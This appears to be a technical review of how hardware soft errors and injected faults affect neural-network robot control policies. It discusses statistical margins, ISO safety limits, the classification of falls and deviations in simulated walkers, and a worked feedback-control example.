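If a share *p* of *N* independent runs succeeds, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

Wan and colleagues repeated each grid-world test 1,000 times and state that this gives a margin of error of 1%. That holds only if the success rate is below about 3% or above about 97%. At a 50% success rate, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 9,600 runs. Small differences between mid-range success rates may therefore be due to chance.

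When no run fails, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. A better upper bound is the failure rate *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *N* runs. Solving (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. After 1,000 runs without a fall, the chance of a fall per injected fault could still be as high as 0.3%.

The same rule applies to beam tests, with fluence in place of *N*. To show with 95% confidence that a chip is below 10 FIT, a tester must expose it to 3.9 × 10⁹ neutrons per square centimetre without seeing an error. At ChipIR this takes about 19 minutes. Without a beam, it would take 300 million hours of operation.

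If errors do occur, the precision of the failure rate depends on the number of errors. Coelho and colleagues collected at least 100 events for each of four small test programs, which gives a margin of about 20%. With only 10 errors, the true average could be anywhere from about 5 to 18. Percentages based on a few errors are just as uncertain. For example, 82.86% of erroneous *Humanoid* runs stopped early, which matches 29 out of 35. If those were the counts, the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 92%.

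Better sampling can reduce the number of injections needed. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) group the numbers in each layer by how much a given bit flip would change them, then inject more faults into groups that contain many numbers and whose effect is hard to predict. For faults in intermediate values, this took on average 45 times fewer injections than an earlier method with the same target precision. The gain would probably be smaller for an 8-bit policy, because flipping a given bit of an integer always changes it by the same amount. For a robot, grouping the injections by the moment in the stride may be more useful.

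Injecting many faults doesn't make up for testing few situations. Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults, but into calculations on only 640 images. Injecting 10,000 faults into one policy from one starting position gives a precise failure rate for only that policy and position. A robot test should vary the starting position, the moment of the fault and, if possible, the policy, by training several with different random seeds.

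### What the safety standards limit

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets a limit of 10 FIT. Bodmann and colleagues conclude that the Edge TPU exceeds this limit by up to 18 times. They apply the limit to a single device, whereas *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) applies it to a chipset.

The standard applies to larger units. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that it starts from an "item", a vehicle function whose hardware includes at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. Engineers work out which failures of the item could hurt someone and set safety goals to prevent them. The target for random hardware failures that violate such a goal is 10 FIT at ASIL D, the strictest of four levels, and 100 FIT at the two levels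 below. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) likewise describes the measure as an average probability of failure per hour over the lifetime "of the item".

All the parts share the 10 FIT, so the limit on a single chip is stricter than the comparison suggests. In Schildbach's example, one control unit uses up 3 FIT and leaves 7 for everything else. The limit is also looser in one respect, because only dangerous failures count towards it, whereas the 176 FIT include every crash and every wrong output, however small. To find out how far the chip is from meeting the standard, a tester would therefore have to multiply the error rate by the share of errors that endanger someone, rather than rely on the factor of 18.

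Most robots are not road vehicles. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the control systems of machinery, sorts safety functions into five performance levels by their rate of dangerous failures. IDEC's *Group safety standards / ISO13849-1*, a guide from a maker of industrial safety switches, lists the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level. The table converts these ranges to FIT.

| Standard | Level | Dangerous failures in FIT |
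|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | below 10 |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B and C | below 100 |
| ISO 13849-1 | e (strictest) | 10 to 100 |
| ISO 13849-1 | d | 100 to 1,000 |
| ISO 13849-1 | c | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| ISO 13849-1 | b | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| ISO 13849-1 | a | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Even if all 176 errors were dangerous, the rate would fall within the band for level d. The rate alone would not qualify the chip for that level, which also depends on backup channels and on how many failures the system detects. The rate must also cover the whole chain from sensor to power switch, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's statutory accident insurers.

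A learned policy may not belong in this calculation. IDEC does not count the parts that control a robot arm's speed and position as safety-related, because a separate circuit stops the arm if someone opens the guard door. But cutting the power to a walking robot may make it fall, so the policy that keeps it upright may have to count as part of the safety function. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so the edition offers little help with that case.

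## Sorting the outcomes: falls, early stops and recoveries

A tester has to look at what the robot did after each chip error to work out how often such errors endanger someone. Bodmann and colleagues did this for the runs in which the chip's torques moved the simulated body. They compared speed and position at every step with those in a reference run, which had the same start but no faults, and sorted the runs with silent errors into three classes.

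- **Finished without error.** At least one earlier step was wrong, but the last step was correct.
- **Finished with error.** The robot completed the expected number of steps, but its final speed, position or reward was wrong.
- **Not finished.** The run stopped early.

A run counts as a *critical error* if it finished with error or did not finish. The label therefore covers both a robot that staggers, catches itself and ends up slightly behind the reference run, and one that falls flat. For safety, the share of runs that stopped early is more useful than the share of critical errors.

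### Results by robot

Humanoid and Walker2D stopped early in more than four out of five runs with a silent error. Hopper's runs split evenly between the three classes, and Half-Cheetah always finished, mostly with error. Bodmann and colleagues give only percentages, so the counts in the table are inferences, the smallest whole numbers that produce those percentages.

| Body | Stopped early | Smallest count that fits | 95% interval for that count |
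|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 82.86% | 29 of 35 | 67% to 92% |
| Walker2D | 81.82% | 9 of 11 | 52% to 95% |
| Hopper | one third | 1 of 3 | 6% to 79% |
| Half-Cheetah | none | unknown | not meaningful, because no rule could stop it early |

Other figures in the study fit the same counts. For Humanoid, the study twice gives 84.38% as a share of the critical errors, which matches 27 of 32. That would mean 29 early stops, three runs that finished with error and three that finished without. For Walker2D, shares of 60% and 70% fit ten critical errors, which leaves one run that finished with error and one that finished without.

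Multiples such as 58 of 70 would fit too, and the published error rates suggest there should have been more errors. At those rates, 62 hours in the beam would produce well over a thousand errors if the chip was computing for most of that time. Perhaps most of the beam time went to the runs without the simulator.

If the counts really are this small, they can't show whether Humanoid or Walker2D copes better. They do support the claim that, for these two policies, a visible chip error led to an early stop more often than not. However, the intervals account only for chance, and the study tested just one trained policy per body.

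The percentages leave out crashes as well as masked faults. For Humanoid, crashes were about as frequent as silent errors, so the classification omits roughly half of the errors the researchers detected. Some of the omitted errors could also make a robot fall.

The share of early stops depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a tester injects 1,000 faults, of which 700 have no effect, 100 crash the program and 200 produce a wrong torque. If 166 of those 200 runs end early, early stops make up 83% of the wrong-torque runs but only 17% of all injected faults. The 83% can be compared with the beam study's result, but the 17% is a better estimate of how often a random fault will cause an early stop.

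### What makes a run stop early

Bodmann and colleagues assume that an early stop means a fall, but this depends on the simulator's limits for height and posture, which differ from one robot body to another. The table gives the limits for the current versions, and the documentation lists no changes to them since the versions used in the beam study.

| Body | The run ends early if |
|---|---|
| Humanoid | the torso is lower than 1 metre or higher than 2 metres |
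| Walker2D | the torso is lower than 0.8 metres or higher than 2 metres, or tilts by more than 1 radian (57 degrees) |
| Hopper | the torso is lower than 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees) |
| Half-Cheetah | no such rule |

Walker2D also stops if a number in its state is no longer finite, and Hopper if one goes beyond ±100.

The Half-Cheetah task "never terminates" before its time is up, according to *Half Cheetah*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. The foundation's older page, for the version used in the beam study, also lists no condition for ending a run except the limit of 1,000 steps. A Half-Cheetah run therefore could not have been classed as "not finished", even if the robot lay on its back for most of it. In one run the robot stayed still, and that run counts as finished.

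Half-Cheetah has no rule that ends a run early, which is enough to explain why none of its runs stopped early. Bodmann and colleagues attribute this result to its four-legged layout and its inability to fall sideways. But Walker2D and Hopper are also two-dimensional, so they can't fall sideways either, and both had runs that stopped early. Having a front leg and a hind leg may still help, but the absence of early stops isn't evidence that it does.

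The distances are better evidence. In 96% of its critical errors, Half-Cheetah covered more than 80% of the expected distance, and in 80% of them it covered more than 95%, so it must have kept running at close to its normal speed in most cases. A fair comparison with the other bodies would still need the same definition of a fall for all of them.

In their conclusion, Bodmann and colleagues write that Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Walker2D fall in more than 80% of cases, but their results contradict this for Half-Cheetah. They may have meant critical errors, which also include runs that finished with a wrong speed or position. The figures in the results section are safer to quote.

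For the other three bodies, an early stop usually means the robot has fallen or started to fall. A walker that leans by 57 degrees is almost certainly falling, but a hopper that leans by 12 degrees may not be. A walker can also trigger a stop without falling if it jumps too high. Humanoid starts with its torso at 1.4 metres, so a deep crouch could end its run. Because the simulation ends as soon as a limit is crossed, nobody can see whether the robot would have caught itself.

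### When the errors began and where the robots stopped

Bodmann and colleagues also recorded how far the robots got. Humanoid covered no more than 70% of the expected distance in 84.38% of its critical errors, while Walker2D covered no more than 60% of the distance in 60% of its critical errors. They conclude that Walker2D tends to get further, and suggest that Humanoid's upper body makes it easier to destabilise. They may be right, but the two figures use different cut-offs. If two of Walker2D's ten runs with critical errors ended between 60% and 70% of the distance, its share at the 70% mark would be 80%, close to Humanoid's.

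The first wrong step came in the first half of the run in 84.38% of Humanoid's critical errors and in 70% of Walker2D's and Half-Cheetah's. From this and the distances, Bodmann and colleagues conclude that a fault does not make the robot fall immediately but upsets its balance in a way that the policy can't correct. Two separate histograms can't establish this, because they don't show how long each robot took to fall after its fault. They are consistent with a robot that suffers a fault at 45% of the run and falls at 46%, and also with one that suffers a fault at 10% and staggers on until 60%. To measure the delay, a tester has to subtract the step of the first error from the step of the fall in each run.

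Falls should come somewhat more often from early faults than from late ones, because a fault in the last few steps has too little time to bring a robot down. For Walker2D, 7 of 10 is also consistent with faults that strike evenly throughout the run.

For Humanoid, this explanation is probably not enough. If the inferred counts are right, only three of the 35 runs with errors were not critical. Even if all three had their first error in the second half, 27 of the 35 runs would have had theirs in the first half, and evenly spread faults would produce a split that uneven only about once in a thousand tries. One possible cause is a wrong weight that stays in the chip's memory after a run and corrupts the next run from its first step. Bodmann and colleagues kept the weights on the chip between steps, and they don't mention reloading them between runs. If this happened, a single neutron could have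 caused the errors in several of the 35 runs, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the intervals in the table.

The last measurement compares the robot's position when it stopped with its position at the same step of the reference run. For Walker2D and Humanoid, most differences were within 0.4 metres in either direction. Robots ahead of the reference run fell about as often as those behind it. One walker went backwards before it fell.

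Bodmann and colleagues take the small differences as a sign that even a slight deviation can cause a fall. But forward position is a poor measure of how badly a fault has disturbed the body. If a walker stops instantly while its reference run continues at 3 metres per second, the gap between them reaches 0.4 metres in 0.13 seconds, or about 17 control steps. A robot that topples that quickly will show a small difference even if the wrong torque was large. The tilt of the torso and the angles of the joints just after the fault would be more informative.

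The small differences suggest that most of these robots kept close to their normal speed until shortly before they stopped, because being off balance for long would usually have left them further behind.

### Evidence from physical robots

All of these falls happened in a simulator. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the robot models date from around 2012 and "are not realistic relative to actual robot systems". No one seems to have run a comparable test on a physical walking robot since the beam study came out in 2024, so the closest evidence comes from robot arms and a wheeled toy.

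*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports trials on a real six-joint arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with emulated random faults in the model's weights, and in 14 of 20 without faults.

The faults are unlikely to have helped, so the difference is probably chance. With 20 trials each, the 95% intervals are roughly 58% to 92% with faults and 48% to 85% without, so the test could have missed a large loss of performance. The result is mild evidence that random weight faults are often harmless in a large network, on a task where the robot doesn't have to keep its balance.

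Faults in a real arm are not always harmless: according to *FATCAT* (2026), deliberately induced computing faults made one move abruptly.

Older work used conventional controllers. Yayla (2017), in *Deep Investigation for Fault Tolerance and Soft-Error Handling on Control Applications*, tested a Lego robot that uses a light sensor to follow a line on the floor. In the experiment that the thesis builds on, injected faults steered the robot towards the outside of the track. The robot tolerated up to ten wrong control steps in any 16 consecutive steps.

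A walking robot may tolerate far fewer wrong steps than a line follower, which can often steer back after drifting off course. The method could still be useful for walkers, because a tester can increase the number of wrong steps within a fixed window until the robot fails, which measures tolerance instead of giving a single pass or fail. Yayla also distinguishes a robot that needs extra steering from one that leaves the track and can't find it again. The beam study's "critical error" would cover both.

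Coloma, Espinosa Peralta and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of ionizing radiation on robotic trajectory movement and electronic components*, used an electron beam to irradiate microcontrollers that were driving motors and, in later experiments, a three-joint arm. In their first experiment, an unprotected controller failed after about 27 minutes and a radiation-hardened one after about 28. Until then, the joint error was just under 0.3 degrees with the unprotected controller and 0.1 degrees with the hardened one. Neither controller recovered after a restart.

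Accumulated radiation caused this damage, so the results don't show how a single neutron would affect a policy. But they do illustrate why a test should record movement errors and shutdowns separately. The two controllers lasted almost equally long but differed clearly in movement error.

*Reliable control for robotics* describes a demonstrator that lets an audience flip single bits and watch the effect on a robot. The paper gives no failure rates.

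Tests on a physical walker would be harder to interpret than simulations, because robots with learned controllers also fall when nobody injects faults. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports that a small two-legged robot with a learned policy fell 38 times on pavements, unpaved roads and other ground. If a tester had injected a fault before each of those runs, they might have blamed the chip for all 38 falls.

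A physical test therefore needs many fault-free runs under the same conditions, preferably mixed at random with the faulty ones. If the robot fell in 5% of fault-free runs and 15% of faulty ones, the tester would need about 140 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs may be feasible, because the Berkeley robot's 38 falls caused only two hardware failures, from loose screws and glue, and after most falls the researchers had it running again within 3 to 5 seconds.

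### A better way to classify runs

It is better to classify outcomes first by why each run stopped. The newer simulation software from mujocolab has separate checks for a time limit, a bad orientation, a low body height and invalid numbers in the physics. Invalid numbers mean that the simulation has broken down, which is not the same as a fall. Logging these causes separately takes little effort and avoids having to guess later why a run stopped.

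Gymnasium also lets testers switch off the early stop for Humanoid, Walker2D and Hopper. They can then use one definition of a fall for every robot, such as the torso touching the ground, and keep the simulation running to see whether the robot recovers.

The tester should watch every robot for the same length of time after the fault, say five seconds, to avoid the bias against late faults. Walker2D's default run lasts only eight seconds, so this requires longer runs.

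Testers must also choose what to measure. In *Analyzing the Impact of Data Errors in Safety-Critical Control Systems*, Askerdal, Gäfvert and colleagues (2003) judge a data error by the control error it causes. Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, in *Silent Data Corruption in Robot Operating System*, argue from tests with drones that accurate results also require measures of the whole mission, such as flight time and success rate. Testers of walking robots need both kinds of measure, because a robot can almost fall without affecting the mission measures, and control error doesn't show whether it completed its task.

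For the control error, the measure that Coloma and colleagues used for their motors also works for a walker:

error = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*),

where *d* is the distance between the faulty run and the reference run at each of *n* steps. Calculating it separately for position and tilt helps to distinguish a robot that is merely late from one that is losing its balance.

Even fault-free runs differ because the starting position varies slightly. The tester should therefore run the policy many times without faults and take, for example, the middle 95% of the results as the normal range. Each faulty run belongs in one of the following classes.

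| Class | What happened |
|---|---|
| Masked | Every command matched the one that a healthy chip computes for the same state |
| Crash | The program or chip stopped; the tester notes separately whether the robot then fell |
| Recovered | At least one command was wrong, but the robot returned to its normal range and stayed there |
| Degraded | The robot stayed up and carried on with the task, but outside its normal range |
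| Failed without falling | The robot stood still, turned back or left its course |
| Fall | The torso touched the ground, even if the robot got up again |
| Invalid | The simulation broke down |

The published results should give the number of runs in each class so that readers can calculate percentages and margins of error. For each fall, the results should also give the step of the first wrong command and the step at which the robot fell.

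## Finished runs with wrong speed, position or reward

A robot can stay upright and complete its run but still be in the wrong place. For example, if a fault makes a warehouse robot travel 5% slower than its intended 2 metres per second, it covers 19 metres instead of 20 in 10 seconds. It is then 1 metre behind where people and other machines expect it to be. It also reaches the 20-metre mark about half a second late, so it could hit a second robot due to cross that point half a second after the first should have passed.

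Bodmann and colleagues warn that robots arriving early or late can cause collisions that injure people or damage equipment. Arriving early may well be worse, because someone may still be in the way and a robot moving 5% too fast has about 10% more kinetic energy. A watchdog would not react in either case, because the program is still responding, nor would a fall sensor.

### How far off the runs were

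The best example in the beam study is Half-Cheetah, which always ran for the full time. It covered more than 80% of the expected distance in 96% of its runs with critical errors, and more than 95% of the distance in 80% of them. The smallest number of critical errors that fits these percentages, and the 70% that began in the first half of the run, is 50. In that case, 40 runs would have covered more than 95% of the distance, eight between 80% and 95%, and two 80% or less. One of those two was probably the run in which the robot stayed still.

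On the warehouse robot's 20-metre route, the same results would leave it at least 1 metre short in ten of 50 runs, and at least 4 metres short in two of those. The other 40 runs could still include harmful ones, because "more than 95%" also covers runs that went too far, though Bodmann and colleagues describe the overshoots as small.

The later a fault occurs in a run, the more the total distance understates the change in speed. If a robot covers 95% of its normal distance, it ran 10% slower after a fault halfway through, or 25% slower if only a fifth of the run was left.

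The return can be even less sensitive. For a walker moving at 3 metres per second, a 5% loss of speed lowers the return by only about 3.75%, because the bonus for staying upright doesn't change. Errors can also cancel out. If the warehouse robot runs 10% fast for 5 seconds, 10% slow for the next 5 and then returns to normal, its final speed and position are correct, and so is any reward based on distance, even though it was one metre ahead of schedule after 5 seconds. Under the beam study's classes, this run would count as "finished without error". To catch such cases, a tester needs to measure the largest deviation during the run as well as the final one.

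### Three meanings of "wrong metrics"

Bodmann and colleagues write that after a fault a policy may finish its run but report "wrong metrics", meaning speed, final position and reward. The phrase could describe three problems. The robot's behaviour may have changed, and the figures record the change correctly. The behaviour may be sound, but faulty hardware miscalculates the figures. Or each figure may be correct, but an average over many runs hides a rare failure.

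The beam study provides evidence only of changed behaviour, because its simulator calculated speed, position and reward on the Raspberry Pi, outside the beam. If it recorded Half-Cheetah as 5% behind, the simulated body had actually fallen that far behind.

On a real robot, the same computer may run the policy, estimate the robot's position and write the log, so one defect could affect all three. A wrong position in the log doesn't change how the robot moves, but if the policy uses that position as an input, the error soon will.

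### False figures from faulty hardware

There is little evidence of this problem in robots. In *VAP*, Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) injected faults into software for self-driving cars and drones, including the part that estimates a car's position. They measured how often a fault changed the car software's final output and how often the drone's mission failed. Neither measure shows whether the reported position was correct.

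The clearest real case comes from a spacecraft with a conventional controller. *Engineers Investigating NASA's Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* (JPL, 2022) describes how the system that points Voyager 1's antenna began to return invalid data about itself. Some of the data looked random or matched no possible state of the system. The spacecraft otherwise worked normally, and its onboard fault protection did not react. The engineers' one piece of independent evidence was the strength of the radio signal, which had not weakened, suggesting that the antenna still pointed at Earth.

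Engineers later found that the pointing system had started sending its data through an onboard computer that had stopped working years earlier, and that computer corrupted the data (JPL, *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA’s Voyager 1*, 2022). They solved the problem by commanding the system to use the right computer. Voyager's readings were obviously wrong, but a reading that put a robot's position off by 1 metre would look normal.

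A defective processor can return a plausible but false number, as happened in a Facebook data centre. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) traced missing files to a single defective core. When a program on that core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the decimals, it always got 0 instead of 156. With a power of 52, it correctly got 142. The program used this function to work out file sizes, so it treated some valid files as empty and never wrote them to its output. The machine's logs showed no sign of the fault. The same defect in a robot could turn a distance into zero, and a self-test with slightly different numbers would miss it.

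Hardware faults can also corrupt reward calculations. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced faults in a microcontroller that was learning to cross a small grid. The reward for each move should have been 0 or 1, but some faults changed it to about 2.123, and others to a huge negative number or to *NaN* ("not a number", the code a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result).

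They also tested a version that keeps three copies of the learned values and takes a majority vote. They did not repeat the reward faults on this version, but its program reads the reward only once and uses it to update all three copies. A false reward of 2.123 would therefore put the same wrong value into each copy, and the vote could not detect it.

A simple pass/fail check can also miss NaN because, as Slooff and colleagues note, any comparison with NaN is false. If a test program fails a run when "deviation is greater than 0.5 metres", a run with a deviation of NaN will pass. A safer test passes a run only when the deviation is a number between 0 and 0.5 metres.

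Success checks in robot simulators are often wrong even on healthy hardware. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, examined the checks for 142 tasks in three sets of simulated tests for robot arms and found 61 software defects. Forty defects made the checks accept runs that had not met the instruction, and 21 made them reject runs that had. When they corrected the checks and rescored the same runs, the verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a policy's runs.

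Several success checks read the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. In one case, the robot was holding a computer mouse 21 centimetres above a stand when it received the command to open its gripper. The check immediately recorded that the mouse was on the stand, and the run ended as a success. This could distort a hardware fault test, because a one-step fault that changed the command to "open" while the arm was above the target would produce a success.

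### What an average hides

If a policy normally earns a return of 4,000 and a fault halves the return in one run out of 1,000, the mean falls to 3,998, a change of 0.05%. If fault-free returns have a standard deviation of 100, chance alone typically shifts the mean of 1,000 runs by about 3, so nobody would notice the drop.

The problem would be even harder to see in data from robots in service. At the beam study's highest rate of 114 FIT, an eight-second run has about one chance in four billion of containing a silent error. Averages in a fault test should therefore include only runs in which the fault changed at least one command. The results should also include the lowest returns and the share of runs with returns below a fixed limit.

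Averages over different tasks also hide failures. When Song and colleagues corrected the success checks, the X-VLA policy's overall success rate fell only from 64.9% to 61.6%. On the bell-pressing task, it fell from 95% to 20%, because the gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it. For another policy, Evo-1, the corrections changed 5.2% of the verdicts but lowered the success rate by only 2.7 percentage points, because some verdicts changed from failure to success.

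A success rate also counts a smooth run the same as one that nearly failed. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) separately counted recoveries, in which the robot made an error, got back to a valid state without help and carried on. They tested four policies on four tasks, such as packing snacks into a box, using a real, low-cost robot arm. They ran 20 trials of each combination, 320 in total. They injected no hardware faults, so the errors came from the policies and from the arm's imprecise movements.

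| Policy | Successful trials | Recoveries from errors |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 of 80 (33.75%) | 2 of 31 (6.45%) |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 (32.5%) | 1 of 31 (3.23%) |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 (51.25%) | 8 of 39 (20.51%) |
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 (56.25%) | 8 of 26 (30.77%) |

Yu and Qiu conclude that policies with similar success rates can differ substantially in how well they recover from errors. The best example is Wall-X and π0.5, which have close success rates but recovery rates 10 points apart. But with so few errors to recover from, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. ACT and SmolVLA differ by a single recovery. The two stronger policies did recover more often than the two weaker ones, 16 times out of 65 compared with 3 out of 62, but those pairs also differ in success rate.

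Counting recoveries is still worthwhile. Wall-X packed all the snacks in six of 20 trials and recovered from five errors on that task, so perhaps only one of its successes went smoothly. This suggests that a fault test should record how close each successful run came to failing.

A robot can complete every test and still have a fault. *RoboDx* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair robot software, describes a robot that steered back to its route too weakly and lacked the code to slow it down in turns. After an agent corrected only the steering, the robot completed every test mission. The missing code would matter only if something else went wrong. A wrong weight can go unnoticed in the same way if it affects only movements that the test never requires, such as catching a stumble.

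### How far from the reference run is too far

Comparing a faulty run with a reference run can mislead, because two healthy runs that start almost identically can end up far apart. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a simulated walker trained by soft actor-critic, the method also used to train the beam study's policies. They switched off all randomness and changed only the starting angle of the torso, by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards also differed.

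The gap between two such runs grows roughly as

gap after *t* steps ≈ starting gap × e^(*λt*),

where *λ* is the *Lyapunov exponent*, a measure of how fast small differences grow. If *λ* is negative the runs converge, and if it is positive they separate until the limits of the body's movement stop the gap from growing. A gap that doubles every five steps becomes about a thousand times larger in 50. Young and Pugeault found positive values for all three training methods they tested on walking and running tasks. With soft actor-critic, simpler tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart had negative values.

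A tiny error in one torque could therefore put a walker on a different path for the rest of its run without making it walk any worse. Bodmann and colleagues count a run as "finished with error" if any final value is wrong, but they don't state a tolerance or report how much fault-free runs vary. Some of the 40 Half-Cheetah runs that covered over 95% of the distance may have been as good as normal runs.

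Drifting is sometimes harmful, however. Young and Pugeault found that some tiny changes made the walker lose a large part of its reward, even though it did well on average. A bad result after a small fault may therefore be due as much to the policy as to the fault.

The normal range, which covers the middle 95% of fault-free runs, is a fairer threshold than a single reference run. The fault-free runs should use the same chip and number format as the fault test, and their starting positions should vary as they would in service. The tester should then check the range on a new set of fault-free runs, about 5% of which should fall outside it. The tester should compare the measured share with the share of faulty runs outside the range.

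Suppose 95% of the warehouse robot's fault-free runs cover between 19.6 and 20.4 metres in 10 seconds. A faulty run of 19.7 metres then counts as normal, even if its reference run covered 20.1 metres, and a faulty run of 19 metres counts as wrong. If 12% of faulty runs and 5% of new fault-free runs fall outside the range, the faults account for about 7 of the 12 percentage points.

Checking several measures causes more false alarms than checking one. With separate 95% ranges for speed, position and reward, up to 15% of healthy runs would fall outside at least one range. Widening each range to about 98.3% keeps that share at 5% or less.

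The normal range shows whether a fault changed the robot's behaviour, but not whether the change is dangerous. Judging the danger requires a second limit, based on the robot's surroundings. If people work half a metre from its path, a sideways error of half a metre is unacceptable even if it falls within the normal range. If fault-free runs exceed that limit, the policy itself is unsafe.

### Measuring from outside the robot

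A separate computer with its own sensors should calculate the figures. For a physical robot, the sensors could be an overhead camera or light gates along the route. In a simulation, the tester can save every state and recalculate speed, position and return afterwards on a machine that receives no injected faults. The tester should also keep the robot's own figures, because comparing the two sets can reveal a false report.

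| Robot's own figures | Outside measurement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The fault had no visible effect in this run |
| Wrong | Wrong | The behaviour changed and the robot recorded it |
| Wrong | Normal | The behaviour was sound but the figures are false |
| Normal | Wrong | The behaviour changed and the robot's figures missed it |

A robot is most dangerous when it goes wrong while its own figures look normal, because nothing on board would prompt it to stop. This can happen without any fault in the chip. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (2022) describes robots that are stuck while their wheels keep spinning. The position estimate based on wheel rotation keeps changing, but estimates that also use other sensors stay almost constant, and the growing gap between them shows that the robot is stuck.

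In *AutoLab* (2026), a robot at a test site for wireless networks reported that it had completed a 2-metre move. A separate computer combined the robot's sightings of position tags with a map of the site and calculated that the robot had stopped 0.21 metres from its target. This exceeded the 0.15-metre limit, so the computer triggered a correction, which reduced the error to 0.065 metres.

The tag sightings still came from the robot, so a fault in its camera or in the software that reads the tags could have given the second computer wrong data as well. A ceiling camera would avoid this weakness.

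## Why feedback corrects some faults and not others

A policy that reads new measurements every few milliseconds can correct a wrong command only if the chip is computing correctly again and the motors are still strong enough to bring the body back upright. A simple model of a robot tipping over can be used to calculate when both conditions hold.

### A worked example

Let *x* be the robot's lean in arbitrary units, with 0 for upright, and let *u* be the motor command. In one control step the lean changes from *x* to

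*x*′ = 1.2*x* + *u*.

Without a command, gravity increases the robot's lean, *x*, by 20% per step. The healthy policy sends the command *u* = −0.7*x*, so the lean after one step is 0.5*x*. The number 0.7 is the policy's *gain*, the strength of its response to a deviation. The motors can't deliver a command beyond ±0.15. At a lean of 0.75, gravity adds 0.15 per step and the strongest command only cancels that increase, so no command can bring the robot back from a larger lean.

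Suppose the robot is upright and a one-step fault sends a command of 0.15 instead of 0. The lean becomes 0.15. The healthy policy then halves the lean at each step, to 0.075, then 0.0375, and after four steps it is below 0.01.

If the same command stays stuck for four steps, the lean grows to 0.15, 0.33, 0.55 and then 0.81. The lean keeps increasing even after the policy works correctly again and sends the strongest opposite command. If the command had been stuck for only three steps, the robot could have recovered, but it would have needed six full-strength commands before its normal response was enough.

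The lean after *n* stuck steps is 0.75 × (1.2ⁿ − 1). It passes 0.75 once 1.2ⁿ exceeds 2, which takes as long as an uncorrected lean takes to double. Stronger motors would not give the policy more time, because they would also strengthen the stuck command.

A stored fault can be slower to take effect. Suppose a wrong weight cuts the gain from 0.7 to 0.1, so that *x*′ = 1.1*x*. If a small push leaves the robot leaning by 0.05, the lean grows by 10% per step and passes 0.75 at step 29. Even then, the policy uses only about half of the motors' strength. Rewriting the memory at step 28 would still save the robot. Without the push, the robot would stay upright and the fault would go unnoticed.

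Finally, suppose a fault adds 0.1 to every command. The lean settles at 0.2, where gravity and the faulty command cancel out. The robot carries on, but it is off target and a smaller push can topple it. A push of 0.6 would not topple a healthy robot, but it would take this one to a lean of 0.8.

| Fault | Lean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Command of 0.15 for one step | 0.15, then halves each step | Recovery |
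| Command of 0.15 for four steps | 0.81 and growing | Quick fall |
| Gain cut to 0.1, after a small push | Grows 10% per step from 0.05 | Delayed fall |
| 0.1 added to every command | Settles at 0.2 | Finished with error |

The policy can lose a good deal of accuracy to a lasting fault and still work, because any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 makes a small lean shrink. If the chip stores the weight of −0.7 as the 8-bit integer −70, six of the eight bit flips leave the gain between 0.66 and 1.02, and the robot still recovers. Flipping the second-highest bit cuts the gain to 0.06, and a lean of 0.05 passes the limit at step 21. Flipping the top bit reverses the sign, so the policy pushes the robot the way it is already leaning, and the same lean passes the limit at step 6.

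A one-step fault isn't always harmless either. If the robot already leans by more than 0.5, perhaps because someone bumped into it, a single wrong command of 0.15 takes it past 0.75.

The step counts apply only to this model. As a rough physical comparison, a weight on top of a one-metre stick doubles its lean about every 0.22 seconds, or about 28 of Walker2D's 8-millisecond steps, compared with four steps in the model. One wrong command at full strength would then move it about 2.5% of the way to the point where it can no longer recover, instead of 20%. A walking body is more complicated because it also has to put its feet in the right places at the right times. Still, the estimate suggests that a healthy walker should be able to recover from a single wrong command.

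### Short and lasting faults in experiments

In the grid world, Wan and colleagues found that one-step faults barely affected how often the agent reached its goal, while stored faults clearly lowered its success rate. They explain that later moves can make up for one wrong decision. *FRL-FI* found the same pattern when several agents shared one policy.

These results agree with the model, but the grid world is an easy case. An agent that moves to the wrong cell stays there until its next move, so the model's growth factor is 1 instead of 1.2 and waiting does not make the error worse. The agent can recover from any cell except a trap. A walker that makes a wrong movement keeps tipping while the policy responds, so balance leaves less room for error than navigation.

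In Wan and colleagues' drone tests, faults in the input buffer did little damage because they spoiled only one camera frame and much of an image is redundant. Temporary faults in the intermediate values shortened the flights more, and permanent faults there caused the task to fail. This difference supports the idea that duration matters, although the permanent faults also differed in holding bits at a fixed value instead of flipping them.

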